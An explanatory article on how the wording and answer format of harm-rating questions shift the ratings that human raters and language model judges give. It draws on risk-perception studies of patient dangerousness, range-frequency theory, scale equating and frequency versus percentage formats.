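# How Question Format Shapes Harm Ratings from Human Raters and Language Model Judges

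## What a harm rating asks, and the forms the question can take

A harm rating is a judgment of how harmful, risky or unsafe something is. Companies and researchers who work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect many of these ratings to estimate how often a model gives dangerous answers, to compare models, and to train models to behave more safely. Each rating is an answer to a question, and whoever writes the question can word it in different ways.

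In the psychology study *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (1994), young adults read short descriptions of mental patients and judged the probability that each patient would harm someone, whether the patient was "dangerous" (yes or no), and whether coercion was justified to ensure treatment. AI safety data come from answers to similar questions. A *harm label* is any recorded judgment from such a question, whether it is a yes or no, a category or a number.

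Take one case. A user tells a chatbot that their blood pressure tablets make them dizzy. The chatbot replies that they can stop the tablets today and see whether the dizziness goes away, and it never suggests calling a doctor. A rater who reads this exchange could get any of five questions:

| Form | Question |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is this answer unsafe? |
| 1–5 risk | How risky is this answer, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely)? |
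| Percentage | What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that a user who gets this answer comes to harm? |
| Count | Out of 100 users who get this answer, how many would come to harm? |
| Severity | If a user did come to harm, how bad would it be, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic)? |

The percentage question and the count question both ask for *likelihood*, or how probable harm is. A *probability format* expresses likelihood as a chance for one case, such as 10%, and a *frequency format* as a count in a group, such as 10 out of 100. These are arithmetically equal, so a rater with a firm estimate should give matching answers.

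*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, regardless of how likely it is. Raters answering the 1–5 question give a *risk score*, a single rating of "risk" or "harmfulness" for which they must combine likelihood and severity themselves. The European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) likewise defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no rule for combining them. Two raters can therefore agree on every fact and still give different scores, for example because they disagree about whether a 1% chance of a stroke is riskier than a 30% chance of a headache.

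Some researchers deliberately leave that weighing to the rater. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, had 100 people rate 150 chatbot prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They gave an example for each end of the scale (a question about the weather in Seattle for 0) and told people to use their own values and judgment to place everything else in between.

A yes/no question about harm has an implicit threshold. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians tagged a chatbot answer "unsafe" if some element of it could harm a patient who acted on it. One example in their instructions was a chatbot recommending isotretinoin, an acne drug, to a pregnant woman. The word "could" sets a low threshold, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm meets it. The definition also covers only patients who follow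 the advice, while the count question above covers everyone who gets the answer, including those who ignore it. A rater who expects half the users to ignore the advice should therefore give a count half as large as a rater who expects everyone to follow it.

Examples on a scale also influence the rater. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) has separate seven-point scales for likelihood and severity, which feed into an overall safety score. The top point on the likelihood scale, "virtually certain" harm, has the example "Stop taking prescribed medication immediately". The blood pressure answer is nearly identical to this example, so a rater using the scale has a strong hint to choose 7. If asked how many users out of 100 would come to harm, the same rater might give a number well below 100.

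### Giving a number and reading a number

All five questions require the rater to make a judgment. The *answer format* is the form that judgment must take, including the options on the scale. A percentage question that offers 0%, 10%, 20% and so on has a different answer format from one that also offers 1%, 2% and 5%.

In other situations, a person reads and reacts to a number that someone else has already produced. A product manager might read that 10 out of 100 users would come to harm from an answer, and then decide whether to block it. The form in which this person sees the number is the *presentation format*. *Communicating Violence Risk* contrasts two such forms for a hospital patient's risk of violence, "20 out of 100 patients" and "20% likely". Two formats can differ by only a percent sign. In an experiment described in slides from Decision Research, an organization that studies how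 people judge risk, one version had "10%" of every 100 similar patients committing a violent act after discharge, and the other had "10" of every 100.

Using frequencies instead of percentages has opposite effects on judged risk depending on whether they are the answer format or the presentation format. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read case summaries of real patients. Those who had to answer with a frequency gave lower likelihoods on average than those who answered with a probability. But people saw more risk when a patient's dangerousness was described with a frequency than with the equivalent probability. Predicting answers to the count question from the presentation effect would therefore give the wrong result.

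### Who supplies the labels, and where they go

People supply some harm labels, and software supplies many of the others. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to rate or label text in place of a human rater. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the common arrangements: the judge scores a single response, for example from 1 to 10, picks the better of two responses, or scores a response against a reference answer. In each case the prompt serves as the questionnaire, and whoever writes it chooses the answer format.

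Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which tests a model by trying to get it to produce harmful output. LLM judges appeared in 35 of the papers, human annotation in 13, and classifiers (models trained to sort text into safe and unsafe) in 39, with many papers combining methods. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The judge prompts ranged from a single line asking for a 1–5 rating to a rubric with many rules. Researchers therefore quite often take the question behind their harm labels from a borrowed prompt or tool rather than choosing it deliberately.

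Harm labels can also enter *preference data*, records of which of two or more model responses is better. A rater sees two replies to the same user and picks the one that is safer, more helpful, or both. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cites two well-known uses. Chatbot Arena compares language models using large numbers of human choices between pairs of responses, and the AlpacaFarm framework collects and simulates human preferences for training models.

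Researchers can also score two responses separately and treat the one with the better score as preferred. This works badly when many responses get the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared single-response quality scores with choices that GPT-4 had made between the same responses. On a 1–5 scale, one judge, Llama 70B, gave the response GPT-4 preferred a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as agreement raised the figure to 92.6%, so in 42.5% of pairs the judge gave the same score to two responses that GPT-4 had chosen between.

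Labels from models can depend on labels from people, because developers train some judges on human preference data. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that these judges inherit the biases and inconsistencies of the human labels. If a question's format distorted those labels, a judge trained on them could learn the distortion.

### Level and order

Suppose two groups of raters estimate the percentage chance of harm from each of five chatbot answers about medication. The question differs between the groups, perhaps in the options on the scale. The numbers in this example are invented.

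| Chatbot's advice | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| A. Take the tablet with food | 2% | 10% |
| B. Take a missed dose a few hours late | 5% | 20% |
| C. Add a painkiller from the supermarket | 10% | 30% |
| D. Halve the dose for a week | 20% | 50% |
| E. Stop the tablets today | 40% | 80% |

*Level* is how high the ratings are, and it differs a great deal here, with averages of 15.4% and 38%. *Order* is how the raters rank the items, which is identical in both cases.

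To count how many of these answers are harmful, a researcher needs a *cut-off*, the rating at or above which an item counts as harmful. With a cut-off of 20%, two answers count as harmful by the first group's ratings and four by the second group's. The *prevalence estimate*, the share of items in a set that receive a given harm label, is therefore 40% for the first group and 80% for the second, even though the groups agree entirely about which answers are worse.

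Real prevalence estimates are sensitive in the same way. When Wan and colleagues changed only the cut-off on one set of 1–5 ratings from an LLM judge, the share of responses counted as harmful fell from 4.6% (ratings of 3 or higher) to 1.3% (only 5s). With a different judge, which scored from 0 to 10, the share varied only between 5.6% and 6.2%, because nearly all the scores were at one end of the scale or the other. The effect of moving the cut-off therefore depends on how many items score near it.

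Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, had an LLM judge score 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using the overall safety scale of Kempermann and colleagues, on which low scores mean danger. They counted scores of 3 or below as high-risk, which covered between 21% and 26% of conversations, depending on the country. They describe this cutoff as their own convention, and their breakdown by score implies that a cutoff of 2 would have given between 14% and 20%.

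Comparisons between studies also need a stable level. Draelos and colleagues found 5% to 13% of answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The gap between those figures and the 21% to 26% doesn't show that chatbots got worse, because the rating methods differed. Physicians produced the lower figures by giving single answers to short questions a yes/no tag. The higher figures come from an LLM judge using a seven-point score, with each conversation taking the score of its worst message. The direction of a scale can also differ. In *Protocol for human evaluation of generative artificial intelligence chatbots in clinical consultations*, a "medical harmfulness" rating of 5 means harmless.

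Other uses depend only on the order of the ratings. Both groups' ratings would rank the five answers identically, so a developer using either set would prefer C to D as the safer reply. Preference data mostly record only order, so a shift that raises every rating doesn't affect them as long as it preserves the order and doesn't give different items the same rating.

A safety leaderboard that ranks chatbots by their share of harmful answers depends on the level of the ratings as well as their order. Suppose one chatbot wrote answers A and E and another wrote B and C. With the 20% cut-off, half of the first chatbot's answers are harmful by either group's ratings, but the second chatbot's share is zero by the first group's ratings and 100% by the second's. The chatbots therefore swap places on the leaderboard, even though both groups put the answers in the same order.

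A researcher who knows the size of the shift can correct for it. Raising the second group's cut-off to 50% restores the first group's verdict on every answer. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar correction, calibrating judge scores to a human baseline, after finding that humans and judges often ranked items in the same order but scored them at different levels. It adds that rescaling cannot fix an unstable target. Human ratings are such a target if they change with the question.

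Level and order also call for different statistics. A correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect match: Pearson's *r*, as *Fostering Responsible Innovation in Health* explains, captures a straight-line relationship, while Spearman's rho compares only the ranks. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same label beyond what chance would produce. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula as

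κ = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*),

where *Po* is the observed agreement and *Pe* the agreement expected by chance.

For the five answers above, rho is 1 and *r* is 0.99. But with the 20% cut-off, the groups give the same yes/no label to only three of the five answers, so *Po* is 0.60. Agreement expected by chance is 0.44, given how often each group's ratings count as "harmful", so kappa is a poor 0.29. If a paper reported only the correlation, the groups would look interchangeable.

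This happened in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), which compared an LLM judge with a human rater on program code before and after a language model had tidied it up. Their rankings were similar (rho 0.77), but the before-and-after gap in the judge's scores was 2.8 times the gap in the human's. The comparison used one rater and 20 pairs, so the exact multiple is uncertain. Kappa can understate agreement, because it requires identical labels when a study may need only consistent ones. In *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer*, an experiment on learning, kappa between raters who scored test answers was 0.82 in one condition, while their total scores correlated at 0.97. The correlation was the relevant figure for comparing groups.

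There are three views of why ratings change when the question changes. The first is that raters keep the same sense of which items are worse, and the scale affects only the number they write down. The second is that the judgment itself changes, because ten harmed people out of a hundred are easier to picture than a 10% chance, and picturing them makes the item seem more dangerous. The third is that the questions measure different things, so a rater can give the same item a low likelihood and a high severity without contradiction.

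## The view that format moves the numbers and leaves the order alone

The view that only the numbers move fits in one line of notation from Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), who had people evaluate hypothetical students from their exam scores:

*G*ᵢₖ = *J*ₖ(*s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the rater's impression of item *i*, *k* is the context in which the rater encounters it, and *G*ᵢₖ is the resulting rating. *J*ₖ is the judgment function, the rule the rater uses in that context to turn impressions into points on the scale. For a harm rating, the context includes the answer format. On this view, a new format changes *J* but not *s*. As long as *J* gives higher ratings to items that seem worse, the overall level of the ratings can shift a lot while the items stay in the same order.

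### Two scales for the same patients

The best evidence comes from two experiments in Paul Slovic and John Monahan's *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*. In the first, 191 paid adults, most of them students, read 32 descriptions of mental patients. Each description combined eight facts, such as whether the patient had ever assaulted anyone, often got angry or had delusions. One patient, T.D., was a 25-year-old bus driver admitted for the first time, with no history of assault and many friends. Participants judged the probability that each patient would harm someone in the next three years, then answered yes/no questions about danger and forced treatment.

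The groups differed only in their options for the probability question. Ninety-five people chose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The other 96 had a scale with many small numbers: less than 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, then steps of five points up to 40%, and finally "greater than 40%". Someone who thought a patient had a 70% chance of harming somebody could still circle the top option.

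On the 0–100% scale, 48% of the answers were 50% or higher, but on the small-number scale, only 3% were "greater than 40%".

The second experiment repeated the first with 137 forensic clinicians, mostly psychologists, who had practiced for 12 years on average. They saw only eight of the patients.

| | Students, 0–100% scale | Students, small-number scale | Clinicians, 0–100% scale | Clinicians, small-number scale |
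|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average judged probability | 44% | 12% | 41% | 19% |
| Answers of 30% or more | 75% | 16% | 64% | 29% |
| Patients labelled dangerous | 37.0% | 30.5% | about 33% | about 33% |

So the level of the ratings fell by more than two thirds for the students and by more than half for the clinicians, but the order of the patients barely changed. When Slovic and Monahan averaged the ratings for each patient, the averages on the two scales correlated at .95 for the students and .99 for the clinicians. The clinicians' averages put the eight patients in the same order on both scales, including a tie for third place. The ratings also depended on the same facts on both scales. A history of assault was the strongest predictor of the students' averages on each scale, with correlations of .77 and .69.

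These strong correlations are between averages, and averaging over dozens of people removes most individual noise. Each participant used only one scale, so the experiments can't show whether a single rater would keep the same order after switching. The patients also varied a lot, from people like T.D. to people with a record of assault, frequent anger and few friends. Patients that different are easier to tell apart than a hundred chatbot answers that are all slightly bad.

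The averages for the small-number scale depend only slightly on how one codes the open-ended options. Slovic and Monahan counted "greater than 40%" as 70%, and the two lowest options as zero. The students' average would be 11.5% if every "greater than 40%" meant 41%, and 13.5% if every one meant 100%. For the clinicians, the corresponding range is 17% to 22%, still far below 41%.

The choice of scale matters, however, when a researcher applies a cut-off. If judgments of 30% or more count as high-risk, the students' ratings give a prevalence estimate of 75% on one scale and 16% on the other. Published separately, the two figures would seem to describe two very different groups of patients, although both describe the same 32 people.

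The same number also meant different things on the two scales. Students who gave a patient 40% then called that patient dangerous 24% of the time on the 0–100% scale and 97% of the time on the small-number scale. For clinicians, a patient rated at 20% had a 2% chance of being called dangerous on the first scale and a 53% chance on the second. Raters apparently have a much more alarming patient in mind when 40% is near the top of the scale than when it is a little below the middle.

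### Why the options pull the answers

Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had treated the options as if they were numbered 1 to 11, or 1 to 13, and had paid little attention to the percentages. One piece of evidence is the probability at which each person started to say "dangerous". Most people applied a fairly consistent cut-off, saying "dangerous" at or above a certain probability and not below it. On the 0–100% scale, 74% of the students they could analyse would have fit this pattern perfectly if three or fewer of their 32 labels had been changed. The median cut-off was 60% on the 0–100% scale and 20% on the small-number scale, but both are about 60% of the way up their lists of options.

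The published counts allow a similar check on all the answers. If one numbers the options from bottom to top, the students' average answer was 44% of the way up the 0–100% scale and 40% of the way up the other, close to what one would expect if they went entirely by position. Clinicians paid some attention to the numbers, with average answers 41% of the way up the first scale and 51% of the way up the second. Had they gone entirely by the numbers, the second figure would have been about 77%, because every belief of 50% or more would have ended up in the top option. Twelve years of practice therefore moved them perhaps a quarter of the way from answering by position to answering by the numbers.

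Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, argue that response options influence answers because people treat a questionnaire as one side of a conversation. They assume that the researcher chose the options for a reason, so they take the middle of the scale to be roughly typical and the ends to be extreme. In one experiment, people reported how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than 2½ hours", 16.2% reported more than 2½ hours. When the options ran from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4½ hours", 37.5% did.

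The effect disappeared when people could first refresh their memory, for example by looking through a TV guide, and it was larger when they reported on somebody else's viewing. This suggests that people rely on the response options when they have little other information. Harm raters usually have very little, since they can't look up facts such as how many users stop their blood pressure tablets on a chatbot's advice. A scale with five options below 10% is therefore one of their few hints about what size of answer is normal.

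People who read a completed scale take the same hint. In *Response Scales as Frames of Reference*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) showed 67 doctors and 80 first-year medical students a patient's tick beside "about twice a week" for a symptom such as lack of energy. This option was near the top of one scale and near the bottom of the other. Doctors rated the severity of the lack of energy at 4.13 out of 10 when the option was near the top and 2.30 when it was near the bottom. The scale influenced them as much as it did the students. However, the doctors otherwise knew only each patient's age and sex, and a full medical history might well have weakened the effect.

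#### Range-frequency theory

The other items in a batch matter as well as the options. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people place an item on a scale by a compromise between two things: where it lies between the lowest and highest items they have seen, and how many items it beats. This is *range-frequency theory*. Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, give it as

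*J*ᵢ = *w* · *R*ᵢ + (1 − *w*) · *F*ᵢ

*R*ᵢ = (*S*ᵢ − *S*min) / (*S*max − *S*min)

*F*ᵢ = (*i* − 1) / (*N* − 1)

*S*ᵢ is the item's value, and *S*min and *S*max are the lowest and highest values in the batch. *R*ᵢ is the item's position in that range. *F*ᵢ is its relative rank, where *i* is its place counting from the lowest and *N* is the number of items. The weight *w* runs from 0, for someone who judges only by rank, to 1, for someone who judges only by range.

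Suppose a rater senses chances of harm of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% for the five earlier chatbot answers about medication, A to E. Answer C, the supermarket painkiller, lies 8 points above the lowest item in a range of 38 points, so *R* is 0.21. It is third of five, so *F* is 0.5. With *w* at 0.5, *J* is 0.36. The rater should therefore put C a little over a third of the way up whatever scale is used. The option nearest that position is 40% on Slovic and Monahan's 0–100% scale and 5% on their small-number scale.

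Both *R* and *F* go up as an item gets worse, so under the theory a milder item never gets a higher rating than a more harmful one in the same batch. Within a batch, then, the theory fully supports this view. But raters who agree perfectly about harm can still produce a dataset with the wrong order if they see different batches. Suppose a second rater has exactly the same sense of harm and sees A, B and C along with two other mild answers, at 1% and 3%. B now has an *R* of 0.44 and an *F* of 0.75, which makes *J* about 0.6, or 60% on the 0–100% scale. If a researcher pools the two raters' work, the data will include the second rater's 60% for B (a missed dose taken late) and the first rater's 40% for C, although both raters think C is worse.

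The theory fits experimental data well, with some variation between people. Tripp and Brown gave 40 students 69 payments each and asked them to rate their satisfaction with each one from 1 to 7. All the students received the same total. Those who mostly got payments near the top of the range gave an average rating of 4.49, compared with 3.77 for those who mostly got payments near the bottom. The full formula was the best fit for 21 of the 37 students with usable data, range alone for 8, and rank alone for 8. A single correction for all raters will therefore be wrong for some of them.

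Raters also seem to settle into a scale quickly. In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) had 27 people sort whole numbers into five ordered categories, one at a time, with a running average on display for each category. After only five or ten numbers, the category averages were already similar to those after 30. If harm ratings work the same way, the first few items in a batch have an outsized influence on how the rest are rated. Raters also compare items with things outside the batch. In *Am I abnormal?*, people's judgments of whether they were depressed or anxious depended mainly on where they thought they ranked among other people, and less on how severe their symptoms were. A content moderator who has seen years of terrible material may similarly compare each item with worse examples than a student does.

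### Moving the numbers back

If a format changes the ratings but not their order, a researcher can correct for the change. Several methods do this, and they need different amounts of data.

The simplest method is to use *anchors*, items that every group of raters sees. Slovic and Monahan suggested "marker" patients, whose positions on the scale experts would agree on in advance, or well-known events with known probabilities. A rater could then place a new patient between two markers instead of guessing what 20% means. Researchers can also mix anchors in with the other items without telling raters. If two groups average 15% and 38% on the same 20 hidden anchors, the researcher can measure the gap between them directly.

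Anchors affect the ratings of other items because raters compare those items with them. Schwarz and Hippler describe an experiment in which people rated various drinks as more typically German after vodka than after beer. In a harm study, a bomb-making recipe among the anchors could likewise make bad medical advice seem less harmful. This doesn't distort comparisons between groups if every group gets the same anchors in the same places, but a study that adds a few vivid examples can't then be compared with an older one.

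*Equating* goes further and converts each point on one scale to a point on another. One standard method uses ratings of the same items by similar groups. If 75% of the ratings on one scale are 30% or higher, the method matches 30% to the point on the other scale that roughly 75% of ratings meet or exceed. Slovic and Monahan didn't make a conversion table, but their counts for the students are enough to make one.

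| 0–100% scale | Share of answers at or above it | Closest match on the small-number scale | Share of answers at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 1% | 87% |
| 30% | 75% | 2% | 74% |
| 40% | 61% | 5% | 61% |
| 50% | 48% | 10% | 46% |
| 60% | 33% | 15% | 35% |
| 70% | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| 80% | 10% | 35% | 10% |

With this table, the researcher with the 30% cut-off would use 2% on the small-number scale and get nearly the same prevalence estimate. The table also shows why no single multiplier would work, because 20% on the first scale is 20 times its match on the second, while 80% is little more than twice its match. In the first five rows, the matching options are in the same place counting up from the bottom, as they would be if people counted options. For example, 20% and 1% are both third, and 60% and 15% are both seventh.

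However, the equivalent rating depends on what is matched. Matching by shares pairs 60% with 15%, while matching by the students' median cut-offs for "dangerous" pairs it with 20%. If the options are matched by how likely patients were to be labelled "dangerous", the best match is 25%. A researcher who wants comparable prevalence estimates has a reason to prefer the first method, and one who wants a rating to trigger the same decision has a reason to prefer the last. Either would be wise to report how much the result changes with the method.

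Equating in this form treats a group of raters as a unit. *Rasch-type models*, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, separate the item from the individual rater. For a yes/no question such as "Is this answer unsafe?", the basic model is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*h* − *r*))

where *h* is how harmful the item is and *r* is how harmful an item has to be before this rater says yes half the time. If *h* is one unit above *r*, the rater says yes 73% of the time. A stricter standard of proof, with *r* two units higher, brings this down to 27%. Slovic and Monahan's participants had personal cut-offs for "dangerous" anywhere from 30% to 90% on the 0–100% scale, and *r* is a way of representing such differences.

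For a scale with several options, a common extension is

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *h* − *r* − *t*ₖ

The left side is the log of the odds that the rater picks option *k* over the option just below it. The new term, *t*ₖ, is the difficulty of moving up to option *k*. Each format has its own set of *t* values, which keeps the format effect out of *h*. The researcher needs some overlap, such as items that several raters share, because otherwise a harsh rater with mild items looks the same as a lenient rater with harmful ones.

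A researcher can also test this view by estimating *h* for every item separately from each of two formats, putting both sets of estimates on a common scale, and comparing them. If the estimates agree up to noise, the format changed only the numbers. If some items are systematically higher in one format than in the other, the format changed the judgment of those items, and no conversion table will fix that. The test assumes that harmfulness is one quantity, but there is no single *h* to estimate if some raters go mostly by likelihood and others mostly by severity.

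### Where the view runs into trouble

Conversions between scales don't carry over well from one group of raters to another. In the students' table, 30% on the 0–100% scale equals 2% on the small-number scale. For the clinicians, 64% of answers were at or above 30% on the first scale, but 82% were at or above 2% on the second. The clinicians' best match for 30% is 10%. Part of the reason may be that they saw 8 patients and the students saw 32, but range-frequency theory implies that a new batch needs a new conversion anyway. It is therefore risky to equate two scales using paid online raters and apply the result to physicians.

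The students' yes/no labels are harder to reconcile with this view. Both groups answered the same question about whether a patient was dangerous, and only the response options on the preceding question differed. Yet "dangerous" labels were less common with the small-number scale (30.5% against 37.0%), as was support for forced treatment (40.4% against 48.6%). Nearly all of the difference in "dangerous" labels came from students who gave the label to nobody. There were 17 of them among the 96 students with the small-number scale and 3 among the other 95. The remaining students used the label at almost the same rate in both groups, about 37% and 38%. Apparently most students labelled patients much as they would have with the other scale, but a minority, having circled one small number after another, decided that none of the patients was dangerous. That minority's judgment itself seems to have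 changed. The clinicians showed no such effect, perhaps because they had a working idea of a dangerous patient that didn't depend on the number they had just circled.

A defender of the view could reply that "dangerous" is also a rating, with its own *J*, and that a number the rater has just circled is part of the context. This is fair, but if *J* can account for any change in level, even when the question is identical, then only a change in order can count against the view.

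Order is not always as stable as it was for the 32 patients. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked people how deadly various causes of death were, using four arithmetically equivalent questions. One group estimated how many people die for every 100,000 who have a disease, while another estimated how many survive for each one who dies. For diabetes, the typical estimate worked out at 52 deaths per 100,000 with one question and 5,666 with another. The orderings were similar, with rank correlations of .72 to .83 between questions. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each group had only about 40 people. But the list ran from dental problems to cancer, so one would hope for correlations higher than .72. Changing the whole question seems to disturb the order more than changing the options does.

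The doctors' ranking of symptoms in the symptom study also changed somewhat with the scale. When the symptoms were ticked near the bottom of the scale, doctors rated stitches in the chest as most in need of a doctor's visit, at 6.33 out of 10. When the symptoms were ticked near the top, chest stitches came third, at 5.78, behind vomiting and an aching back, whose rating was 6.25 instead of 4.48. Schwarz and colleagues used different pairs of scales for different symptoms, which may account for some of this, and the change for chest stitches alone could easily be chance. Still, an uneven shift is enough to reorder items whose ratings start close together. The scale has more influence on how doctors rate a backache than a sharp chest pain, which worries them whatever the scale.

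Options can even change what people think the question is about. Schwarz and Hippler describe a study in which people reported how often they felt "really annoyed". Those who saw low-frequency options later gave more extreme examples of what annoyed them, presumably because they inferred that the researcher meant rare, serious annoyances. The same could happen with "harm". A scale that begins at "less than 1 chance in 1,000" might lead a rater to think of stabbings, while one that begins with 0% and 10% might lead a rater to include shoving. The two groups would then be answering different questions, and an equating table would convert the probability of one event into the probability of another.

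Even if a researcher equates two scales perfectly, so that their ratings are comparable, the ratings may still be false. The clinicians gave one patient an average of 52% on the 0–100% scale and 27% on the small-number scale. Equating shows that these are the same judgment, but not which is nearer the truth, if either is. Agreement on order doesn't guarantee truth either. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people's judgments of how often various things kill were highly consistent and systematically biased. People overestimated rare causes of death, underestimated common ones and exaggerated some specific causes.

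A shift in the numbers may not matter much for safety work that relies on order alone, such as choosing the less harmful of two replies, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether a patient's risk justifies locking them up, or whether a chatbot harms one user in 50 or one in three. Slovic and Monahan thought that decisions about patients needed actual rates of violence, from studies that follow patients over time. They also hoped that a better question might get raters to think about the quantity itself, and suggested, among other things, asking how many out of 100 similar patients would be violent.

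## The view that format changes the judgment itself: frequencies against percentages

Slovic and Monahan soon tried asking for frequencies. With Donald MacGregor, they surveyed forensic psychologists and psychiatrists and found that frequencies had two opposite effects. Clinicians who answered in frequencies gave lower estimates, while clinicians who read frequencies perceived more risk.

The different effects of percentages and frequencies on readers suggest that format can change the judgment itself, not only the rating. In Mellers and Birnbaum's notation, answer options change *J*, the rule for turning an impression, *s*, into a rating. But a clinician who reads "20%" and one who reads "20 out of 100" can answer the same question on the same scale, so *J* should be the same for both. If one of them still rates the risk higher, the natural explanation is that *s* differs.

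### Answering with a frequency

Slovic and colleagues mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of a professional body for forensic psychiatry, and 409 replied. The clinicians read summaries of real hospital patients, judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge, and rated the risk as high, medium or low. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998*, the data archive (Slovic and Monahan, 2013), lists two later surveys with higher response rates, 42.6% and 46.6%.

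The first two studies repeated the 1995 scale experiment with these real cases. Clinicians again gave lower likelihoods when the scale had more small numbers, and neither asking for frequencies nor instructing them in making such judgments removed the effect. Asking for frequencies also lowered the average likelihood. Because the clinicians were still choosing from printed scales, it is hard to know how much of that drop came from the scales and how much from thinking in frequencies.

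A later experiment used an empty text box instead of a scale. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) reports four online surveys of UK adults, run in June and July 2020. The 2,500 participants in survey 4 read short descriptions of five fictional people, ranging from Mel, a healthy 30-year-old, to Sam, an 85-year-old with diabetes and a heart condition. They estimated each person's chance of dying if that person caught COVID-19. Participants were randomly assigned to give their answers as a percentage, as the number who would die out of 100 people exactly like the one described, or as the number out of 1,000.

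Estimates were highest when given as percentages, lower when given out of 100 and lowest when given out of 1,000. The three averages differed for each of the five people. The format mattered most for those at high risk, explaining about 14% of the variation in estimates for Sam and 6% for Mel.

Participants typed their answers into an empty box, so response options could not have influenced them. Arithmetic cannot explain the gap between percentages and counts out of 100 either, because someone who believes the risk is 20% types "20" in both cases. However, arithmetic may have contributed to the further drop with counts out of 1,000. A participant who vaguely thinks of 50 as a large number and types it regardless of the question gives an estimate of 50% when the count is out of 100, but 5% when it is out of 1,000.

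Asking for frequencies also lowered estimates of how likely avalanches were. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, surveyed people who use Scotland's avalanche forecasts, most of them experienced in winter sports. Forecasts contain phrases such as "triggering is likely", and 335 people used a slider from 0 to 100 to put numbers to three of them. One group estimated the percentage chance of an avalanche, another rated their certainty from 0 (certain there would be none) to 100 (certain there would be one), and the third estimated how many avalanches there would be on 100 slopes. The percentage and certainty groups gave similar answers, so the table combines them, using averages calculated from the published figures.

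| Phrase in the forecast | Avalanches on 100 slopes | Percentage or certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering is possible | 28 | 39 |
| Triggering is likely | 50 | 64 |
| Triggering is very likely | 72 | 83 |

The wording may have widened these gaps a little. A person can only trigger an avalanche if they are on the slope, and someone picturing 100 Scottish slopes might imagine most of them with nobody there.

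In another experiment, Ebert and colleagues avoided this problem by specifying that a person crosses each slope. People estimated the chance of an avalanche at each of the five official danger levels, from "low" to "very high". Frequencies led to clearly lower estimates than percentages at the low level and somewhat lower ones at the moderate level, but made no reliable difference at the top three. This is the opposite of the COVID-19 pattern, in which the format mattered most for people at high risk. One possible reason is that everyone rated the five levels in ascending order on the same kind of slider. The median answers of 5, 22, 50, 70 and 90 were spread quite evenly along it. When people space out their answers like this, the format can have little effect on them.

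A researcher could also easily mistake a format effect in this survey for a difference between groups. Nineteen professional forecasters, who answered only in frequencies, put "likely" at 48 on average, close to the average of 50 among members of the public who answered in frequencies. The public's average across all formats was 59. Compared with that figure, the forecasters would appear to use the word for much smaller chances, but nearly all of the gap comes from the format.

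### Whether frequency answers are more accurate

Lower answers are more accurate only when people would otherwise overestimate. People did overestimate in the avalanche survey, but the format corrected only a tiny part of the error. At "considerable" danger, the middle level, the average estimate was 46%. Ebert and colleagues cite research that puts the true chance of triggering an avalanche on a fresh slope at this level at 1% or less. Where people underestimate a danger, as they do with many common causes of death, a format that lowers their answers would make those answers less accurate.

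The belief that frequencies improve judgment owes a lot to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 paper *How to improve Bayesian reasoning without instruction*. Their claim is about a different task, in which people combine several known numbers to work out another. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and a classifier flags 80% of the harmful answers and 10% of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged answer is harmful follows from Bayes' rule:

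P(harmful | flagged) = (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.14

Many people guess something close to 80%. *Natural frequencies* make the calculation easier because they are counts from a single group. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are harmful, and the classifier flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless answers. So 16 of the 114 flagged answers, or 14%, are harmful. The counts already reflect that only 2% of answers are harmful, so nobody has to remember to multiply by that figure.

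A rater who estimates how many out of 100 users would come to harm doesn't have to do this kind of calculation, so this result doesn't imply that the estimate will be better than a percentage. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide to writing materials that help patients choose treatments, likewise treats the chance of a single event and the meaning of a test result as separate topics. Even with natural frequencies, many people still get these calculations wrong. A 2018 paper by Weber, Binder and Krauss is titled *Why can only 24% solve Bayesian reasoning problems in natural frequencies*.

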